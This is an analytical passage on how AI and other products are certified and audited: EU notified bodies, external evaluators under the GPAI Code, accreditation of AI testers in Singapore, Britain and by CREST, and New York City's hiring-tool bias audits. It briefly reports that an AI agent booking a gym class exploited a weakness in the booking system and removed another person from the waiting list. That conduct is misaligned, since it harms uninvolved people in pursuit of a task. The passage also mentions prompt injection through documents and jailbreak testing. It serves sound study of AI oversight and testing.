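Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, point out that the Court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them. DW incorrectly reported that the Court had found TÜV not responsible.

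National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the Court of Cassation set aside an appeal judgment that had cleared TÜV in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent and liable to some of the women who had sued. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, examines what the *Schmitt* ruling means for private certification in EU law generally, beyond medicine.

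The Court's position was reasonable, because a certifier that had to search for fraud everywhere would cost far more and might still miss it. But the rule gives certifiers an incentive not to look. A certifier must act on evidence of a problem but has no general duty to look for it, so it can avoid having to pursue a problem by never checking the invoices that might reveal it.

### Whether the AI rules would catch a similar fraud

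Suppose a company gets a certificate for a face recognition system and then quietly switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. If its release checklist is complete and every form is signed, an auditor who reviews only the paperwork would miss the switch, just as PIP's auditors missed the industrial silicone in its breast implants.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, the notified body examines the system's documentation as well as the company's procedures. It also audits the company periodically and may test the system again during those audits. But it doesn't have to repeat the company's tests, and the annex does not mention unannounced visits, whereas the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires at least one every five years.

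AI should be easier to check than implants because checking it requires no surgery. A notified body could send the same test images to the live system every month and compare the results with those from the certified version. Making this routine would be an inexpensive improvement.

Defenders of the European model can point to its convenience and public supervision. A company can use one mark across the EU instead of satisfying each country separately. The public can look up every notified body and its scope on an official list. A developer can't apply to several bodies at once and keep the most favourable answer, because it must declare that it hasn't applied to any other. Notified bodies must also tell one another when they refuse or withdraw a certificate.

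Critics can reply that the developer usually still chooses and pays the assessor. A body known for strictness may lose customers without ever issuing a refusal that others would hear about. The missing standards make this worse because, until they exist, each notified body has to decide for itself what the Act's broad requirements mean, which gives developers more opportunity to look for a lenient interpretation.

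The supervision of assessors seems to be the strongest part of the European model, and other governments could copy it without the presumption. A presumption makes sense for requirements that an assessor can check reliably, such as whether a system keeps logs. It is much harder to justify for accuracy or robustness, where a good test result supports only a narrow conclusion.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

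The EU does not require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to get a certificate from a notified body before release. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, explains how to do this in its chapter on safety and security.

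The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models. According to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, evaluators need academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They get adequate access, which may include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may learn that a filter blocks dangerous answers without learning what the model could do if someone got past it.

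Under the Code's definition, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. However, the definition does not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. It is also unclear whether free computing of the kind METR receives would count as financial dependence. No public authority approves these evaluators in advance, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies.

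A developer may go without external evaluators if its model is comparably safe to another that has already been shown to be safe enough, or if the developer could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, so the second exemption could apply often, and a developer that starts looking late or offers poor terms may be more likely to need it.

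Under the Code, evaluations should be rigorous, meaning that others can reproduce them, they avoid flaws such as small samples, and they document how the test differs from real use. The public may see few of these details, because signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Omnibus says explicitly that following the Code does not give developers a presumption of conformity. To show compliance, developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but only harmonised standards, or substitute specifications that the Commission adopts, bring the presumption. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, overestimated the Code's legal effect in 2025 when it wrote that following the Code would bring the presumption.

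The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories to the Code must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. If a developer says it could not find an evaluator, officials can therefore ask whom it approached, when, and on what terms.

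## Accreditation of AI testers in Singapore, Britain and international standards

The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to judge whether an outside evaluator is qualified. Accreditation gives that judgement to a specialist body. Most rich countries already have such a body to check medical laboratories, inspection companies and certifiers. Singapore accredited its first five AI testing firms in October 2026. Britain concluded in 2025 that its market was not ready for accreditation and is trying to build a profession of individual assessors first.

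### How accreditation works

An evaluator applies for a defined scope, such as testing customer service chatbots for leaks of personal data. The accreditation body then usually follows these steps:

1. Its assessors read the evaluator's procedures, including how it chooses test methods and handles conflicts of interest.
2. They interview the staff, check their qualifications and watch them work.
3. They look through past reports to see whether the records support the conclusions.
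4. The evaluator corrects any failings, and someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to accredit it.
5. The assessors return for repeat checks. If standards have slipped, the body can suspend the accreditation, withdraw it or narrow its scope.

The assessors see only a sample of the evaluator's work. They might watch one test and read ten of several hundred reports. Accreditation makes a good report more likely, but the accreditation body has probably never read the report a buyer has.

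The repeat checks can also be far apart by the standards of AI testing. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years, with a check at least every two years.

The international organisations ISO and IEC publish separate standards for different kinds of evaluator. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, which must show that their methods are fit for purpose and work out how uncertain their measurements are. Unlike the Illinois audit law, it also requires reports to identify the item tested, mention any departure from the method and state that the results apply only to that item.

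AI testers may find the standard hard to meet. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers estimate uncertainty when they compare models. Laboratories also have few agreed methods to adopt. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

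ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. It bars them from selling advice on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for certifiers that audit how organisations manage AI, including what their auditors must know about the technology.

ISO/IEC 17024, revised in 2026, covers bodies that certify people, typically by examination. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of the Certified Artificial Intelligence Practitioner, a qualification accredited under the 2012 edition. Such a certificate shows what a person knows, but not whether an employer gave that person enough time or access to do a particular test properly.

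### A certified company with an untested model

A company that sells a chatbot for medical questions can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, without anyone having to test the chatbot's answers. The certifier, which has itself been checked by an accreditation body, checks that the company has staff responsible for AI risks, a procedure for assessing how its products affect people, and regular internal reviews.

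The company's procedure might require its chatbot to score at least 95% on a safety test, but let a senior manager approve exceptions. If the chatbot scores 90% and the manager records a reason for releasing it anyway, the company has followed its procedure and can keep its certificate.

The certificate is still useful to a buyer, because a company that doesn't know which AI systems it runs, or who is responsible for them, will struggle to notice when one goes wrong. But a patient who reads "certified to the international AI standard" may well wrongly think that someone checked the medical advice. Patients with PIP implants similarly took a quality audit to mean that someone had checked the implants themselves.

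Accreditation has moved quickly for AI management system certificates. The Singapore Accreditation Council opened its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme for certifiers in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). The British standards and certification company BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier to get ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body. During its pilot, UKAS had a second group of 12 organisations working on their applications. The speed is understandable, since certifiers have audited management procedures for decades and only the subject is new. But because these audits cover management procedures, the most established credential provides very little information about how any model behaves.

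### Singapore's programme for testing firms

Singapore also has a programme for firms that test AI products directly. The minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced it in May 2026. The government wants companies to have their AI tested before they use it, but companies ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

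The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme. It is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for telecoms and media, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Teo stressed that the testers "are not the government". But a government agency's subsidiary chooses them, so buyers can reasonably treat its approval as official endorsement of the firms.

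The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. An applicant must show that:

- it can competently carry out the specific tests it offers
- it has a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore
- its finances are sustainable
- it has the staff and capacity to do the work
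- the business it says it does matches its actual abilities.

The foundation charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. To renew, a firm must show that it is still competent, and the foundation can update its requirements at the same time. Annual renewal suits AI much better than a five-year cycle.

Singapore's published criteria don't cover testers' independence from clients, including whether a firm may test a system it helped to design. The EU, by contrast, bars its notified bodies from consultancy that conflicts with their work. Some testers seem to expect Singapore's programme to address independence. At a foundation event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

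The foundation judges technical skill using guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for applications built on language models. The kit sets out five main risks, suitable tests for each and ways to interpret the results. A 2025 draft named four risks: hallucination (making things up), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to prompts designed to trick the model (The Korea Herald, *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications*, 2025).

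IMDA based the draft partly on a pilot that paired 16 testing firms with 17 companies using generative AI. One of the pilot's main findings was that risks depend heavily on the industry, language and use. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, told The Straits Times that many testers only run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considers this a useful start but not enough, because proper testing has to fit the application, its data and the tools connected to it.

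Accreditors may find this skill hard to assess from documents. They could instead give every applicant the same chatbot with several planted flaws and see who finds them. Laboratories in other fields already do similar exercises, in which they all test the same sample and compare results.

The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced them on October 14, 2026, and said accreditation does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). All except PwC appear among the testers in the foundation's "sandbox", which matches testing firms with companies using AI, so the foundation probably knew their work well. But the foundation also introduces accredited firms to customers and wants the market to grow, which could make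 it reluctant to reject applicants.

### Singapore's warning to buyers

The foundation warns that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An accredited firm has shown that it can assess a documented set of risks. The notice tells buyers that a test does not cover:

- risks that emerge later
- differences between the tested system and the one in use
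- risks from connecting the system to other companies' systems
- any change made after the test.

Buyers remain responsible for deciding whether to accept the risks that are left.

Few official schemes state their exclusions this openly, and the exclusions matter in practice. When Ng announced the accredited firms, he also described an AI agent that someone had asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking system and removed another person from the waiting list, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. A tester could examine such an agent thoroughly and still miss the problem, because the weakness was in someone else's system.

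On the same day, IMDA published a second starter kit, for agents, which covers each action an agent takes as well as the final result. A company buying tests of an agent should therefore ask whether the tester's accreditation includes agents or only simpler applications such as chatbots.

The notice would be more useful if accredited firms had to print it at the top of every report, along with the scope of their accreditation. Buyers and the public are more likely to see a report, or an advertisement quoting it, than the accreditor's website.

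### Why Britain started with people

Britain has a large market for what its government calls AI assurance, meaning ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. But customers had trouble telling good services from bad ones. Several certificates for individuals existed, but none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation.

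The government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

The British government chose to start with the people who do assurance work, a route it calls professionalisation. Assurance firms were struggling to find staff with the right mix of technical and legal knowledge, and recognised qualifications would let them show customers that their employees were competent. BCS, the professional body for IT workers, had already called for a register. The government suggested beginning with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

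The government thought the other two routes premature. An official mark for a bias audit method could lead people to think experts agree on the method when they don't, and firms would find it harder to change the method as knowledge improved. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government also found that firms' services varied too much for one general set of accreditation requirements, and that there were too few standards for accreditation to make much difference soon.

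The lack of agreed methods also makes it harder to certify people, since examiners can't easily mark an exam on bias auditing if experts disagree about how to do it. The government partly accepts this, saying it might be premature to set up a regulated profession immediately. The best argument for its choice is that general skills last longer than methods. Someone who understands statistics and knows when to distrust a client's data will still be useful after today's benchmarks are obsolete.

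But good assessors can't do much if the developer gives them too little time, as happened to SecureBio with Astra, or too little information. To address this problem, the roadmap includes plans for guidelines on what information clients should share. They would be voluntary at first, though the government says it will explore ways to put them into practice.

Progress has been slow. The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, a group to design the profession, in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names BCS as the leader and lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, among the other founding members. In its first year the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information assessors need.

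BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register a likely way for members to show that they follow the code, but leaves open whether the credential will be a certification or a registration. In British usage, professional registration normally involves an assessment of skills, so a register is more than a list of names. In September 2026, the industry group techUK reported in *One year on* that there was still no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set standards.

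Some of the consortium's members could gain from the system they are designing. BSI sells certification, and BCS's chief executive wants the profession to hold "world-class registrations and certifications". These organisations also have much of the relevant expertise, so the government could hardly leave them out. Members like the Ada Lovelace Institute, which doesn't sell certification, may help keep the requirements focused on the public.

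### CREST's accreditation for security testers

CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit founded in 2006, accredits firms that do penetration testing, or breaking into a client's computers with permission to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it launched an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* points out that these systems have weaknesses an ordinary penetration tester may never have met, and that buyers had no independent way to check a tester's expertise.

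CREST assesses a firm's staff, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence the firm uses to support its conclusions. Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

The accreditation covers testing of the whole system around a model, including its instructions and memory, the documents it searches, the tools it can use and other systems affected by its answers. This scope is sensible because an attacker may find it easier to hide instructions in a document the model reads than to defeat the model's own safeguards. Singapore's notice, by contrast, excludes risks from integration with third-party systems.

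CREST's accreditation covers only security. A chatbot could resist every attack and still give bad medical advice to honest users, or treat job applicants unfairly. Buyers might also confuse this accreditation with one that CREST introduced a month earlier for firms that *use* AI in their penetration testing. Using AI to attack ordinary websites does not show that a firm can test an AI system. The earlier accreditation had ten firms in its first group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

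### What a credential shows about one report

A reader with a single report can draw a different conclusion from each credential:

| Credential | What the assessor checked | What it shows about one report |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | A laboratory's methods, staff and records | The laboratory is competent to run the tests in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's procedures for managing AI | Nothing direct about a test result |
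| Certificate for a person under ISO/IEC 17024 | That person's knowledge and skills | A qualified person took part, if the report names them |
| Singapore's accreditation | A firm's testing services, finances and capacity | The firm recently showed that it can do certain kinds of test |
| CREST's AI accreditation | A firm's staff and methods for security testing | The firm knows how to look for security weaknesses in AI |

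None of these credentials shows that the report is right, so the reader still has to check how many tests the evaluator ran and on which version of the model. The reader should also compare the report with the evaluator's accredited scope, because accredited firms often sell services outside that scope.

A credential can still help a client who has received a careless report. Any client can complain to the firm or go to court, but a client of an accredited firm can also complain to a body that can remove the firm's credential.

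### Whether practitioners want accreditation

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the best-known early study of AI auditors, recommended formally evaluating auditors and only "potentially" accrediting them. It also called for mandatory independent audits against clear standards and for disclosure of the main findings. For the study, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing or related work and interviewed ten leaders in the field. The study predates ChatGPT and all the AI schemes described here, so it is better evidence of how the debate began than of what evaluators want now.

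More recent evidence is mostly indirect. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four out of five BCS members in a 2026 survey wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. But BCS's members range from students to senior executives, and most probably don't audit AI. Members who want training also may not want an accreditor to inspect their firms.

Singapore's testing firms are enthusiastic about the programme, which is unsurprising because they hope to win customers through it. British practitioners seem to want clearer expectations. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes them as "largely piecing it together themselves". Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the British government found that firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. This evidence suggests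 demand for training and shared standards, but it does not show how many evaluators would accept the cost and scrutiny of accreditation.

### Evaluators without credentials

The strongest objection to accreditation is that many important discoveries came from people who would never have qualified for it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. In 2018 Buolamwini, then a graduate student, and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Its error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2020 ordinary Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool seemed to favour white faces, and the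 company's own analysis later found a small bias in that direction.

Singapore accredits only companies with a testing business and sustainable finances, so a newspaper or a group of dissatisfied users could not qualify. CREST's requirement for penetration testing accreditation would rule out most academics. These rules are reasonable, since a hospital that hires a tester needs to know that the firm will still exist next year. But they select for commercial firms, which mostly test what their clients pay them to test.

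None of these schemes stops anyone else from testing AI or publishing the results. The danger is that others will start to use the credential as a filter. A developer might give access only to accredited firms, or answer a critic by pointing out that its accredited tester found no problem. A regulator with too many complaints might read only those with a report from an accredited tester attached. Judges might give weight to accreditation when deciding whose evidence to hear.

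Defenders of accreditation can reply that outsiders make mistakes and that developers need some protection from bad research. But accreditation wouldn't have settled the long dispute over ProPublica's findings. The software's maker replied that its scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can be fair by both sides' definitions at once. An accredited laboratory would also have had to choose a definition of fairness, and its accreditation wouldn't have shown which one was right.

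It seems sensible for governments to require accredited firms for audits that the law mandates, while regulators continue to accept evidence from anyone and judge it by its methods. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also recommended involving the people most likely to be harmed by an AI system in auditing it, which would use their knowledge without requiring them to qualify as auditors.

Outsiders could also help keep accredited firms honest. Suppose an accredited tester passes a hospital's chatbot, and a journalist then shows that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in Malay. The accreditor could check whether the firm had tested in Malay and, if it hadn't, whether it had told the hospital so in its report. Accreditation bodies already have to investigate complaints about the firms they accredit, so this would require few new procedures, as long as they accept complaints from people who never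 hired the tester.

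## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The auditors need no accreditation, licence or registration. The law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The law specifies exactly what auditors must calculate, but it lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

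### Which tools need an audit, and who may do it

The law applies to software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can cover software that screens CVs even if a manager makes the final choice, but it does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply.

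The same tool can therefore fall under the law at one company but not at another. An employer needs an audit if it gives a CV score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

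The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The auditor could take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends. The vendor may also commission the audit and supply the data for it.

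The city has no list of approved auditors, and its rules do not require auditors to have training, experience or knowledge of statistics. Illinois, by contrast, requires its AI auditors to have "demonstrated competence."

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 40% of one group and 28% of another, the second group's ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Asian women.

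Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large disparity near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups' rates are equal. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

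US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.20 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the result may expose the employer to a claim under other laws.

A worked example in New York City's rules shows how unstable the ratio is for small groups. Seventeen Native American women applied and the tool selected seven, which gave them a ratio of 0.789, the only ratio under 0.80 in the example. Selecting one more would have raised it to about 0.90.

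For this reason the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The Native American women made up less than 1%, so an auditor could have left out the only ratio below 0.80. The published summary must still give the group's size, its selection rate and the reason for the exclusion, so a determined reader could calculate the missing ratio. In the real audits that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors left out 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

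### What the audit does not test

The audit doesn't check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless to the employer but would get ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough sample.

The audit also does not have to cover age or disability. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50, or everyone whose speech the software could not recognize, could still have excellent impact ratios for sex and race.

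The results may not describe the employer that posts them, either. Employers using the same tool can pool their data, provided that each one contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. Suppose a large employer and a small one do this:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
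| Pooled data | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

The small employer can post an impact ratio of 0.94, although the tool selects its male applicants two and a half times as often as its female applicants. The two companies do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job.

If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where it came from and why the auditor used it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

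### What researchers found when the law took effect

Wright and colleagues studied the law's first months by having 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed.

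The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about employers of, say, warehouse workers.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't check this without knowing how each company makes its hiring decisions. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

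The posted results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool there.

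Employers have a good reason to hide a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably conclude that posting the audit is riskier than withholding it.

The number of posted audits seems to have stayed low. In September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

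### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

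Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Researchers and civil liberties campaigners had already found published audits from all 32 companies, so these were some of the more open employers. The count excludes any company that used a tool and posted nothing.

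The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but complaints rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Complaints would probably be rare even if the hotline routed every call correctly, since applicants can't easily tell that an unaudited tool rejected them.

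The department also had a formal procedure for checking audits and could consult the city's technology office, but it made little use of either. An official reviewing an audit needs some technical skill, because the auditor may have calculated plausible ratios from the wrong data.

Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Citing limited resources, it declined to look proactively for violators or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

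The department has since become larger and more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's guide to the department, *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay.

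The department has also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces in this area, but cites no case brought under it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may give the city better evidence than the posted ratios do.

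### How companies use bias tests in public and in court

A vendor could truthfully advertise that "an independent auditor tested our tool under New York City law and found every impact ratio above 0.80". Many employers would take this to mean that the tool is unbiased, and some might think that the city had approved it. But the claim could be true of a tool that rejects nearly all older applicants, because the law doesn't require the audit to test for age bias.

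Real companies can be even vaguer. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and hiring, stated in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its products for bias. Job applicants suing the company in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked to see the test data, but a federal magistrate judge in California refused their request on May 29, 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

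The judge found that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it, the purpose of the testing was to get legal advice, and the company hadn't submitted the data to a regulator. The fact sheet didn't change this, since publicly mentioning that tests exist does not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still keep the results from the people suing it, as long as it doesn't rely on those results in court.

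By contrast, Workday did not claim privilege over an outside consultant's 2023 audit of its Spotlight tool, done under Local Law 144, according to *AI hiring lawsuit*, a commentary on the ruling. The difference gives companies a reason to do their most thorough tests privately, under a lawyer's direction, and publish only the calculation that New York requires. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias testing for this reason.

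The *Mobley* rulings so far do not settle how much a New York audit proves. Under Title VII, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work, an employer whose tool disproportionately rejects a protected group must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, as National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains. An applicant could use a ratio of 0.70 to help show the disproportion, and an employer could use a ratio of 0.95 to help deny it, although the applicant could answer that the figure came from pooled data. Neither ratio is evidence that the tool is job-related.

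Good ratios also wouldn't help much against a claim of age discrimination, because the New York audit doesn't require testing for age bias. In *Mobley*, older applicants made such a claim against Workday, and in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed them to join together in a collective action.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). The agency filed a brief supporting the applicants in *Mobley*, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has brought no lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI. That apparently leaves out a case it settled in 2023 over software that screened out older applicants. New York City's consumer department can only punish missing audits and notices, so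 the city's law needs other authorities to act on bad ratios.

### Whether a narrow number is better than none

Before the law, applicants and researchers had almost no public figures on how these tools treat different groups. The audits at least give the number of applicants and the selection rates, so anyone can recalculate the ratios. Employers also seem to care about the ratios, since they would have little reason to pay for an audit and then hide it if the result didn't matter. The Workday dispute suggests that an audit done for a public law is harder to keep from a court than a company's private tests.

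The case is weaker if the number is meant to help people compare tools. One employer's ratio may come from its own applicants, another's from pooled data and a third's from test data. Even two audits of the same tool can differ because different people applied.

Selective posting is a more serious problem, because it can make the public record misleading even if every report is accurate. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.80. If 40 employers post good results and one posts a bad one, 98% of the published tools will pass the four-fifths rule, compared with 50% of all the tools. Nobody knows how closely this example matches New York, but the auditors' interviews suggest that the published ratios are much better than those of the whole market.

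A single published audit is probably better than nothing for someone who understands its limits, but the collection of published audits is a poor guide to whether hiring tools discriminate. The city could improve both fairly cheaply. It could require employers to declare which hiring tools they use and why any are exempt, and to file every audit in a public database. Each report could state at the top that the auditor did not test for age or disability bias, and show the employer's own ratios beside the pooled ones.

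Registering auditors would help less. If the city could remove auditors from the register, that might discourage conflicts of interest, but registered auditors would still calculate the same narrow ratio, and employers could still decide not to post it.

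## The AI evaluator as an expert witness under Rule 702

Before an AI evaluator can testify as an expert in a US federal court, the judge must decide whether the evaluator and the proposed testimony satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. This applies even to evaluators on an official register. If a family sues a chatbot company, for example, the company may want an outside evaluator to tell the jury that the product was safe. The judge can allow the testimony, limit it to a narrower statement, or exclude it.

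### What the judge has to find

Rule 702 requires the witness to have expertise from "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side offering the witness must also show that each of the following is more likely than not:

- the expertise will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
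- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

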